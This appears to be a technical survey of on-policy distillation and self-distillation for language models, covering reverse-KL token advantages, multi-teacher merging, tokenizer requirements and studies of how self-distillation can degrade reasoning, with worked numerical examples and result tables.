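Distillation began as a way to compress large models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network to match all the probabilities of a large one (soft targets) instead of only the correct label. In their example, a good classifier shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but a far larger one than "carrot". A plain label contains none of this information about similarity. They divided the logits of both networks by a temperature above 1 before the softmax, which flattens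 the distribution so that the small probabilities have some influence on training.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained on labels and 74 when trained with the large network's soft targets. Hinton and colleagues also removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected one output bias, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

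A language model is also a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, so the same method works at every position of a text. The older approach uses a fixed collection of texts, often written by the teacher, and trains the student to match the teacher's next-token distribution after each prefix. A variant that needs less compute fine-tunes the student on the teacher's text without using the probabilities.

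Both have a weakness that researchers call exposure bias. The student only learns to continue prefixes from the fixed texts, but in use it continues its own. Suppose that, on average, one in every thousand tokens it writes is one the teacher would never write. There is then a 63% chance of at least one such error in the first 1,000 tokens. After that error, the prefix is unlike anything in the training data, so another error is more likely, and each error takes the text further from that data. The teacher's text doesn't show how to recover, because the teacher didn't make the mistake.

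Robotics researchers had already addressed this problem by letting the learner act, having an expert label the situations it got into, and training on those labels. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, applied this method to text by having the student write and the teacher supply probabilities for what the student wrote. They used a teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with 77 million to 800 million. Averaged over the students, the improvement was 2.1 times that of the older methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic problems. The students had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, since a teacher's feedback is of little use on incoherent text.

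In the same month, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, proposed a similar method that trains the student with a policy gradient, as in reinforcement learning. Small students got high teacher scores by repeating phrases, so the researchers drew each token from a mixture of the two models' probabilities, weighted 20% teacher and 80% student.

### The algorithm

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post that the AI company published in October 2025, describes the version that many developers now use. Each training step has four parts:

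1. The student samples rollouts, and the software stores the log-probability of every token.
2. The teacher processes the prompt and the finished rollout in one pass. Because the text already exists, this gives a probability for every token at once, which is much cheaper than having the teacher write.
3. Each token gets the advantage Aₜ = ln π_T(yₜ | prefix) − ln π(yₜ | prefix), where π_T is the teacher and π the student.
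4. The optimiser takes a policy-gradient step with these advantages and treats them as constants.

If training software already penalises drift from a reference model, replacing that model with the teacher can take a single line of code. Training can also use unfinished rollouts, because each token's score doesn't depend on the text after it.

Averaged over the student's own choices, Aₜ is minus the reverse KL between student and teacher at that prefix. Writing out the logarithm splits it in two:

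−KL(π‖π_T) = Σ π(v) ln π_T(v) − Σ π(v) ln π(v).

The first sum is the teacher's average log-probability for what the student writes, and the second term, with its minus sign, is the student's entropy. So the student learns to write tokens that are probable under the teacher while keeping its own distribution spread out.

The entropy term prevents the student from always choosing the teacher's most probable token. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A student that always chooses the first token has an average teacher log-probability of −0.36 and an entropy of 0, for a total of −0.36. A student that matches the teacher's probabilities has an average teacher log-probability of −0.61 and an entropy of 0.61, for a total of 0, which is the maximum.

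### What a discount factor of zero ignores

In reinforcement learning, the discount factor sets how much later rewards count towards an earlier token. Thinking Machines Lab sets it to zero, so each token's advantage includes only that token's log-ratio. Gu and colleagues instead derive the gradient of the reverse KL between whole responses, which includes, for each token, the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response.

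Summing the reverse KL over later tokens matters when the teacher finds a token acceptable but the student can't continue well from it. For example, a proof might have two possible openings, A and B, each with probability 0.5 under both models. The student matches the teacher perfectly after A but lacks the skill to continue after B, where the remaining reverse KL is 1.14. With a discount factor of zero, both openings get an advantage of 0, and the student keeps using them equally. The full objective also counts the reverse KL after B. At its optimum, each opening's probability is proportional to the teacher's probability times e^(−remaining reverse KL), so the student would choose A 76% of the time.

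If the student can match the teacher everywhere, both versions have the same optimum. For a weaker student the optima differ, and the full sum looks better in theory, but it is noisier. It also tends to be lower for long responses, which led students to write empty answers in Gu and colleagues' experiments until the researchers divided the sum by the number of tokens in it. Agarwal and colleagues also leave out the effect of a token on later prefixes, to keep training stable and reduce computation. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that a positive discount factor is more correct mathematically, but found that it didn't improve results.

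### The mistake in 3 + 4 × 2

Rollout C from the earlier example adds before multiplying. It goes "3 + 4 = 7", then "7 × 2 = 14". Its mistake is in the first token, since a correct solution would start with the "4" of "4 × 2". Suppose the two models give its tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Distillation advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3", at the start | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 | −0.58 |
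| "7", after "3 + 4 =" | 0.98 | 0.99 | +0.01 | −0.58 |
| "14", after "7 × 2 =" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.58 |

Almost all the negative feedback falls on the "3". The final "14" is the wrong answer to the problem, but both models give it a high probability because it is the product of 7 and 2, so it gets no feedback. The teacher's probability for a token measures how likely the teacher would be to write it after the same prefix, including any mistakes in that prefix, and not whether the answer is correct.

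Thinking Machines Lab shows the same pattern in a real rollout. The question, from a set of trick questions called SimpleBench, is about ice cubes in a frying pan, and the answer is zero because they melt. A 4-billion-parameter student treats it as pure arithmetic. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family, answers correctly. It gives the largest penalties to tokens that begin the phrases leading the student to the wrong answer. The wrong final answer itself gets no penalty because it is predictable from the text before it. This single chosen example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often the penalties fall where the errors begin.

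### Which direction of KL?

Suppose "3" and "4" are the only possible first tokens. The student assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher assigns them 0.05 and 0.95. Reverse KL at that prefix is then 1.14 and forward KL is 0.70. Both are zero when the student matches the teacher, but minimizing them changes the student differently during training, and produces different approximations of the teacher when the student is too small to match it.

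Estimating reverse KL requires the teacher's probability for only the sampled token at each prefix, whereas forward KL normally requires the teacher's probabilities for many tokens. The sampled token is drawn from the student's own probabilities, so the log-ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's for that token is an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL at that prefix.

Gu and colleagues also prefer reverse KL because a small student may lack the capacity to cover all of the teacher's options. Under forward KL, such a student ends up giving probability to text that the teacher would almost never produce. Agarwal and colleagues tried both directions and several blends (generalised Jensen–Shannon divergences), and found that the best choice depended on the task. On news summaries, moving from forward to reverse KL made the student's outputs less diverse but often better, especially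 at a sampling temperature of 1. The quality differences shrank at lower temperatures.

With reverse KL, the student also learns slowly from tokens it rarely writes. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens 0.5 each and the student gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The gradient of forward KL pushes the rare token's logit up by 0.499, but the gradient of reverse KL pushes it up by only 0.007, because the update is multiplied by the student's small probability for that token. This fits Thinking Machines Lab's practice of fine-tuning the student on teacher text, which introduces new tokens, before distilling on the student's text.

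The choice between forward and reverse KL is separate from the choice of who writes the text. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a model that learned from four specialised teachers through forward KL on its own rollouts. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) defends reverse KL for much the same job, arguing that a student merging specialists should concentrate on each teacher's high-confidence continuations. Both models came out of large training runs, so the method can work with either direction.

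### One token, a few tokens or the whole vocabulary

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three versions of the loss by how much of the teacher's distribution they use. For each, the table gives the number of values the teacher supplies for a 30,000-token rollout with a vocabulary of 100,000.

| Version | What the teacher supplies at each token | Values per rollout | Noise in the update |
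|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled-token | Probability of the token the student wrote | 30,000 | Highest |
| Top-k, with k = 32 | Probabilities of 32 tokens | 960,000 | Lower, but an approximation |
| Full-vocabulary | The whole distribution | 3 billion | Lowest |

At the first token of 3 + 4 × 2, the student might write "3" or "4". If it writes "3", the sampled-token version pushes the logit of "3" by −0.99. If it writes "4", that token gets an advantage of +0.86, which pushes the logit of "3" by −0.52. The full-vocabulary version always applies the average of these two pushes, −0.80. The noise from sampling is harmless with only two options. But if the student gives the teacher's preferred token a probability of 0.01, the sampled-token version gives that token direct credit only about once in every hundred times the student reaches that position, while the full-vocabulary version does so every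 time.

Log-ratios can also be extreme. If the student assigns a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher assigns it one in a million, the log-ratio is −13.1, which is enough to dominate a small batch. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore caps the advantage in both directions.

Top-k is a compromise, and it can fail if the loss simply sums π(v) ln [π(v)/π_T(v)] over the teacher's k most probable tokens, where π is the student's probability and π_T is the teacher's. Each term is smallest when the student's probability is 1/e, or about 37%, of the teacher's, so a student trained this way would move most of its probability to tokens outside the list, which the loss leaves out. Ma and colleagues correct this by adding π_T(v) − π(v) to each term, which moves the minimum to the point where the two probabilities are equal. Li and colleagues use the student's top k instead and rescale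 both distributions to sum to one over those tokens. *Micius-Flash* keeps the teacher's top 32 tokens and groups all others into a single category.

Training on a short list of likely tokens usually loses little. In successful runs, Li and colleagues found that the tokens on both the teacher's and the student's top-k lists (the k tokens to which each model gives the highest probability) held 97 to 99% of the combined probability. Training on those shared tokens alone worked as well as training on the full top-k list.

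The full-vocabulary table takes up 6 gigabytes for one rollout, at two bytes for each of its 3 billion numbers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that avoids storing the table by saving only the output of the teacher's last hidden layer, a much shorter list of numbers for each token, and recomputing the logits from it during training. The software also sorts the training samples by teacher, so that only one teacher's final projection has to be in a processor's memory at a time.

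DeepSeek's report says it did this because the sampled-token version gives noisy gradients and often makes training unstable. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that ignoring the teacher's probabilities for the other tokens may do more harm when one student has to combine many specialists. This is plausible, though other laboratories have used the sampled-token version to train large models with several teachers.

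### Why the two models need the same tokenizer

All three versions compare the two models' probabilities for the same token after the same prefix, so both models must use the same tokenizer, the fixed procedure that splits text into tokens. Suppose the student splits "14" into "1" and "4", but the teacher has a single token for "14". Even if the teacher's vocabulary also contains "1", the teacher's probability for that token excludes every number it writes as one longer token, so it isn't comparable to the student's probability for "1".

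A teacher and student with different tokenizers can be compared on text instead of tokens, for instance by adding up the teacher's probabilities for all tokens that begin with "1". *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) uses byte prefixes in this way, and some training software now supports such pairs. The simple method still requires a shared tokenizer, so developers usually pick a teacher from the student's own model family.

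The teacher's owner must also allow access to its probabilities. The sampled-token version needs only the log-probability of a given text, which anyone can compute with an openly released model. An online service that returns only finished answers can supply training text but can't score the student's tokens.

### From one large teacher to a dozen specialists

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the classic use of this method, in which large models train small ones. Alibaba's Qwen team trained six smaller models, from 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters, with its 32-billion and 235-billion-parameter models as teachers. The students first trained on text generated by the teachers. They then generated their own text and learned to match the teachers' probability distributions at each token. According to the report, this took a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage training used for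 the largest models.

More recent systems use distillation to combine skills. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and conversation requires different rewards and settings, and improving the model in one area often makes it worse in another. Developers now train a separate copy of the model for each area, then use the copies as teachers for a single student. Each prompt goes to the teacher for its subject.

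When a student learns from several teachers at once, its most likely token can be one that every teacher rates as unlikely. Sending each prompt to one teacher avoids this. If a student minimises the average reverse KL to two teachers at the same prefix, its best distribution is the geometric mean of theirs, rescaled to add up to one. Suppose one teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.900, 0.001 and 0.099, and the other gives them 0.001, 0.900 and 0.099. The student would then give the third token a probability of 0.62, although both teachers give it only 0.099. The loss in *DeepSeek-V4* is a weighted sum over all teachers, but the report also describes the student as learning from whichever expert suits the task.

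Xiaomi used this method to train MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. By default, its developers add a multiple of an outcome-based advantage, such as GRPO's, to the teacher's log-ratio, so the student isn't limited to imitating the teacher. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) shows the finished student outscoring the best teacher for each benchmark on eight of twelve benchmarks. On one of the eight, a set of competition mathematics problems, the student's score rose from 76.9% to 84.4%, compared with the teacher's 82.6%. The outcome reward may explain how the student outscored its teachers.

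The report's results contradict its claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the student improved from 42.5% to 45.4%, less than a third of the way to the teacher's 51.7%. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, even though the best teacher in that domain was the student itself before distillation. The teachers of Xiaomi's next model include a frozen copy of the student, which *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes as an anchor against drift. The drop in creative writing suggests that including such a copy doesn't always prevent drift.

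Ma and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained one teacher each for mathematics, instruction-following and software engineering, then tried several ways to combine the three skills in one student. On their scale, 0 is the score of the model before reinforcement learning, and 1 is the score of a student that matches the teacher in each area.

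| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| On-policy distillation from three teachers | 0.94 |
| Reinforcement learning on all three areas at once | 0.88 |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' text | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning on one area after another | 0.78 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 0.33 |

On-policy distillation and fine-tuning on the specialists' text use the same teachers and differ mainly in whether the student or the specialists write the training text, so comparing them tests the drift argument. On instruction-following, fine-tuning did slightly better than the teacher. On software engineering, where the model acts over many turns and an early mistake can affect everything after it, fine-tuning closed 65% of the gap to the specialist and on-policy distillation closed 95%. Exposure bias predicts this pattern, but the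 evidence covers only one model and three areas.

Ma and colleagues run each teacher as a separate service that starts scoring a rollout as soon as it is finished, while the student is still generating others, so the teachers add little delay. They also start the student and all its teachers from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so the models begin close together and the first log-ratios are small.

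For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous model with distillation from more than ten teachers. It still trained the teachers with fine-tuning and GRPO. The Solar Open 2 developers used twelve specialists as teachers, with the distillation loss as the only objective. They point out that the amount of computation the teachers need depends on the number of rollouts, not the number of teachers, because only one teacher scores each rollout.

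### Restoring what later training damaged

A teacher can be an earlier checkpoint of its student rather than a larger model or a specialist. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from Z.ai, describes reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agent tasks, then for general conversation. Each stage can weaken abilities learned in earlier ones. To restore them, the developers added a last stage that used the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers and the sampled-token log-ratio as the advantage. This stage needed only one rollout per prompt, compared with 32 in the reasoning stage, because the advantage comes from the teacher and not from comparing rollouts within a group.

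Thinking Machines Lab measured this kind of repair in a small experiment. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B on them. The model learned the documents but became worse at following instructions. Mixing in chat answers generated by the original model reduced the damage, but no mixture prevented it. LoRA, a method that restricts how far the weights can move, didn't prevent it either, and the model learned less. The company then used distillation to train the damaged model on ordinary chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

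| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points lost on instruction-following. The score on the documents also rose, although the teacher had never seen them. Thinking Machines Lab describes this as positive transfer from the recovered chat skills. The lab used distillation on the milder case, so these figures don't show whether it could also restore the model that had fallen to 45%.

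Fine-tuning a model on its own answers can make it worse, so this is not an equivalent repair to on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers that the same model had just generated, which in theory should change nothing. Its instruction-following got worse at every practical learning rate. The company's tentative explanation is that each batch, being a finite sample, differs a little from the model's true distribution. Every update therefore changes the model slightly, and soon the training text no longer matches what it would write. Fine-tuning gives each token a coefficient of 1, and the resulting updates cancel only on average. In on-policy distillation, every log-ratio is exactly zero when student and teacher are identical, so even a single rollout leaves the model unchanged.

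An old checkpoint used as a teacher can also undo progress, because its probabilities describe the model before its later training. Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled it towards its own earlier version on mathematics problems, and the model lost almost all of the improvement. Thinking Machines Lab's teacher had not been trained on the company's documents, but it scored only answers to chat prompts. In GLM-5's last stage, the prompts for each teacher come from that teacher's own training set.

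## Can a model given extra information act as its own teacher?

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that is better than the student, and for the strongest models there may be no such teacher. Self-distillation makes one by changing the prompt. A model that fails a problem will often solve it after reading a worked solution or an error message. The same network can therefore be the student, with the ordinary prompt, and the teacher, with the extra text added. Training then works as in ordinary on-policy distillation, with the advantage

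Aₜ = ln π(yₜ | prefix, extra information) − ln π(yₜ | prefix).

The training step treats the teacher's probabilities as constants. Otherwise the model could also close the gap by learning to ignore the extra information.

### A failed program and its error message

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the average of a list, and the model's whole answer is the line "return sum(xs) / len(xs)". One of the tests passes in an empty list, and Python stops with the message "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero". Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use such messages in a method called SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation). The teacher's prompt contains the question, the error message and an instruction to solve the original question correctly. The teacher then scores the old line as if it were a fresh attempt. The probabilities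 might look like this:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "return", at the start | 0.85 | 0.10 | −2.14 |
| "sum", after "return" | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| "/", after "sum(xs)" | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| End of line, after "len(xs)" | 0.95 | 0.30 | −1.15 |

GRPO would treat all four tokens alike. SDPO gives "return" the largest penalty, because the teacher gives a higher probability to an "if" that checks for an empty list. It also penalizes the end of the line, since a check could still follow at that point. SDPO compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens at each position, so it can also directly raise the probability of "if", although the student never wrote it.

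In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, Qwen3-8B was asked for all numbers from 1 to n. It returned a range that included n and received the feedback "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities differed sharply from the student's for only a few tokens, at the point where the range has to change.

The teacher's prompt leaves out the failed program. When the researchers added it, the teacher's own attempts produced the same test output as the failed program 30% of the time instead of 10%, and the student's accuracy after training was 44.5% instead of 48.3%.

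### What goes into the teacher's prompt

Two other groups published closely related methods in the same month, January 2026. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning), which gives the teacher an expert's demonstration. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces OPSD (on-policy self-distillation), which gives the teacher a reference solution. SDPO relies on feedback from the environment, while SDFT and OPSD rely on ground-truth material (*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, 2026).

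| Method | Extra information | Verifier during training? | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | Error messages, and a rollout that passed if there is one | Yes, to produce both | 48.8% against 41.2% for GRPO on contest programming (Qwen3-8B) |
| SDFT | A demonstration or a source text | No | 89% against 80% for supervised fine-tuning on new facts (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) |
| OPSD | A reference solution | No, but every problem needs a trusted solution | 64.8% against 64.0% for GRPO on competition mathematics (Qwen3-8B) |

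On the 131 newest programming questions in LiveCodeBench, where Qwen3-8B started at 27.9%, SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the generations. SDPO doesn't use the pass-or-fail result as a reward in its update, but the tests still supply the error messages and identify the programs that pass.

On science questions and tool use, where feedback showed only whether an answer was right or wrong, SDPO used a successful rollout as the worked solution for failed ones. It averaged 70.2% on these tasks, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO scored higher on some, such as biology.

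Error messages are most useful when no rollout has passed and GRPO provides no learning signal. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on programming questions with a pass@64 below 0.03, where the original model had less than a 3% chance of writing a correct program in 64 attempts. Training on the feedback from one question at a time took a third as many attempts to find solutions as repeated sampling.

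Shenfeld and colleagues justify SDFT with the same relation that DPO uses, which expresses reward in terms of the log-ratio between the optimal policy and a reference policy. The optimal policy is unknown, so they assume that the model approximates it when given a demonstration in its prompt. The log-ratio then acts as the reward, so they don't have to specify one.

For this to work, the teacher has to succeed at the task and stay close to the student. On a tool-use benchmark, giving Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct demonstrations raised its score from 42% to 100%. Each demonstration contains the right tool call, so the score alone is limited evidence, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found all of them valid. The teacher stayed closer to the original model than a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 nats compared with 1.26.

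For the test on new facts, the model was trained on articles about natural disasters in 2025, after its original training data ended. SDFT's lead over fine-tuning grew to 98% against 80% on questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid. SDFT also kept more of the model's older abilities, but it took about 2.5 times as much computation.

OPSD trains on up to 30,000 mathematics problems with solutions. The teacher's prompt includes an instruction to write a fresh solution in its own words, but the teacher only scores the student's text. OPSD uses one rollout of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO uses eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. OPSD raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score on three competition sets from 37.1% to 43.4%, while GRPO raised it to 37.7%.

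The gains on larger models are smaller than they look. The 64.8% for Qwen3-8B comes from the best checkpoints in the run. After the full 100 steps, OPSD scored 63.4%, slightly below GRPO's best. OPSD also still depends on an outside teacher, because a more powerful model wrote the reference solutions, though that model is not part of the training loop.

All three methods depend on how well a model can use what is in its prompt. SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. SDFT did worse than fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points at 7 billion parameters and seven at 14 billion. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports that SDFT also does much worse when the extra text contains only final answers instead of full solutions. The paper's own method first trains the model to revise its answers. The teacher then needs only the verifier's 0 or 1 to produce a different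 score for each token. This method beat GRPO and SDFT by at least 4.8% on average.

### Does the signal fall on the cause of the failure?

In the made-up probabilities for the empty list, the teacher and student disagree most at the token that caused the error. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance*, an analysis from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examined where the largest disagreement falls in real code. At the position with the largest KL divergence between teacher and student, the disagreement centred on tokens unrelated to the program's logic in 45 to 71% of cases. These were often comments or docstrings, which describe code and have no effect when it runs. The analysis classified the token at that position as the primary cause of the failure in only 1.1 to 8.9% of cases.

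These percentages describe only one position in each program, so a smaller signal at another position could still mark the bug. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that self-distillation works by finding mistakes.

In the same analysis, the teacher took over at the point of largest disagreement and wrote the rest of the program, which gave a correct solution in 13.3% of cases. Replacing only that one token with the teacher's choice and letting the student continue gave a correct solution in 9.9%, about three-quarters as many. So changing a token can help even if that token isn't the mistake. For instance, a comment such as "handle the empty list" makes a check more likely in the code below it. The teacher's low success rate also shows its limits. It has the same weights as the student and often can't fix the program even with the feedback.

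In an ablation, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's token scores over each rollout, so that every token in it got the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, so part of SDPO's gain comes from the information in the feedback rather than from how the scores are distributed across tokens. That distribution also matters, because scoring the 100 most likely tokens separately at each position did better still.

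Zhao and colleagues found a similar imbalance in mathematics. Disagreement could be far greater on words that connect steps of reasoning than on numbers and operators, so those words dominated the training signal. The researchers capped each vocabulary entry's contribution, which prevented a drop in accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B.

Feedback can also fail to help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to a 120-billion-parameter model on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast code for graphics processors. The teacher's prompt included compiler results, error traces and running times. The model scored 26.3% with this feedback and 30.4% without it. The paper suggests that feedback may be redundant on tasks where the environment already gives a detailed numerical reward.

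### Why a teacher with the answer can discourage checking

A teacher with the solution in its prompt can skip work that the student has to do. Suppose solving an equation gives two candidate roots, only one of which is valid. The student can check both by substituting them into the equation, which always identifies the valid one, or guess and be right half the time. If it checks with probability 0.8 and guesses otherwise, its accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%.

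The teacher has the valid root in its prompt, so it checks with probability 0.05 and states the root immediately with probability 0.95. The first token of a check therefore scores ln(0.05/0.8) = −2.77, and the first token of an immediate answer scores +1.56. If the student matches these probabilities, its accuracy falls to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 52.5%. The teacher also raises the valid root's probability on each problem, but this doesn't help on new problems if the student can't identify the valid root without checking.

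The full reverse-KL objective counts later disagreement, but this helps only a little. If the teacher gives the valid root a probability of 0.99 and the models agree after a check, the optimal student still guesses 79% of the time. The objective measures the student's agreement with a model that has more information, whether or not the student can justify the same confidence.

Sometimes the extra information leaks more visibly. Shenfeld and colleagues saw students begin answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when the students' prompt contained no text. The students learned this from the teacher, which had the extra information and would naturally write such phrases. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens suppressed these phrases, but the researchers call this a heuristic fix.

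### Experiments on lost reasoning ability

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how a solution in the prompt changes a model's writing, in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, 100 problems that it solved on some attempts but not most. They counted how often it used ten words that tend to express uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

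| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Full solution with reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Uncertainty words became rarer even relative to length, falling from 14 to about 5 per thousand tokens. To test whether this matters, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. Training on answers written without help lowered its accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems, only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on answers written with the full solution in the prompt lowered it to 20.2%.

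SDPO did similar damage when Kim and colleagues used it to train the same model on about 14,000 mathematics problems, with full solutions as the extra information. The model's AIME24 performance fell by about 40%, whereas GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the reasoning from the solutions made the drop smaller, but the model still ended below its starting point. Updating the teacher during training made the drop larger, because the teacher picked up the student's growing confidence.

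One experiment tested whether losing the uncertainty words causes the decline. It used GRPO but gave each of the ten words an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in correct rollouts. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This shows that discouraging such words can do harm, but not that it explains all of SDPO's losses.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, fine-tuned four models on their own reasoning with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. All four got worse on AIME24. The DeepSeek model fell from 50% to 30%, and Qwen3-8B-Base from 16.7% to 3.3%. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so Qwen3-8B-Base went from solving five to solving one.

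These results seem to contradict SDPO's successes in chemistry and programming, where it also made answers much shorter. Kim and colleagues point to the narrow range of problems in those experiments. A model trained repeatedly on the same few kinds of problem can do without much checking. The chemistry set has six main problem types, and the programming run used the same 131 questions for training and evaluation, though the evaluation added hidden tests. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores. With 512 problems it fell behind GRPO, and even with the full dataset it scored below the original model on unseen benchmarks.

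*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (October 2026) reaches a broader negative conclusion. It re-examined SDPO and OPSD on code, science, tool use and mathematics, using Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and OLMo-3-7B. The reported gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems, and the paper attributes most of them to overfitting or to the transfer of reasoning behaviour the model already had. The updates also aligned only weakly with the policy gradient of the reward. This can happen when, as in the two-root example, the teacher pushes the student to guess but the reward favours checking.

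The damage isn't inevitable. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions using demonstrations without reasoning, accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7% and answers became only about a tenth shorter. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data cut accuracy to 23.5%. The limited damage under self-teaching fits Kim and colleagues' finding that solutions without reasoning change the teacher's style much less.

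### Choosing a teacher for each token

One proposed repair varies how much of the solution the teacher gets. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher*, score every token with seven teachers, all the same model. One has the full solution, and the others have half or three-quarters of it, taken from the beginning, the end or a random stretch. All seven have the final answer. Their method, MTA-OPSD, has two steps:

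1. The teachers vote on whether the student's token should become more or less likely, according to the sign of their log-ratios.
2. From the majority, the method picks the teacher with the largest KL divergence from the student and uses its distribution as the target.

The researchers based this on a relay experiment in which they cut a student's rollout at some position, let one teacher write the next 64 to 256 tokens, and had the student finish. The teacher that most improved accuracy at one position was also the best at another position in the same rollout only about half the time. But each teacher's score at a position came from only four completions, so some of this variation is probably noise.

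They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and averaged accuracy over three competition sets.

| Model | Before training | SDPO | OPSD | MTA-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.1 | 49.4 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 73.6 | 76.4 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.4 | 76.1 | 77.6 | 79.2 |

SDPO again ended with lower scores than the untrained model at every size, consistent with Kim and colleagues' results. OPSD improved all three models using the same solutions, so the outcome depends on details such as the direction of the KL divergence and the cap on stylistic tokens.

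The ablations on Qwen3-1.7B give less support to the idea that every token needs its own teacher. A single teacher with the first three-quarters of the solution reached 56.2, 0.8 points below the full method. Picking a teacher at random from the majority after the vote gave 56.6. The vote matters more, because choosing the most distant teacher without it gave 52.9. All these scores come from the checkpoint that did best on the test problems, so differences of less than a point mean little.

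MTA-OPSD also doesn't remove the main cause of the problem, since every teacher has the final answer. In the two-root example, all seven teachers could skip the check and vote against it. Scoring each rollout seven times adds computation, although much less than generating seven rollouts.

### Adding a verifier back

Another repair keeps the final reward and limits the teacher's influence. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, published in June, minimise a sum of three losses:

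L = L(verifier) + β L(self-distillation) + α L(drift from a reference model).

The verifier's part uses GRPO's advantages. The self-distillation part is the full-vocabulary reverse KL from the student to the teacher with extra information, applied only to rollouts with a positive advantage. Its weight β rises at the start of training and falls towards the end, because the teacher can be unreliable early on and too restrictive later.

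Restricting self-distillation to successful rollouts means that only the verifier affects failed ones, which avoids a conflict between the two signals. In a failed rollout such as C from 3 + 4 × 2, self-distillation can raise the probability of tokens that merely follow from an earlier mistake, while the verifier's result lowers it.

Liu and colleagues report better performance and stability than GRPO and earlier self-distillation methods. However, their method loses SDPO's advantage of learning from failed rollouts. The error message from the failed averaging function would provide no feedback, and a group in which every rollout failed would again provide no signal from either the verifier or the teacher.

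Hübotter and colleagues had already tried a simpler mixture, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's advantage and 10% on SDPO's. It helped Qwen3-0.6B, a weak teacher, but with Qwen3-8B it did slightly worse at programming than SDPO alone.

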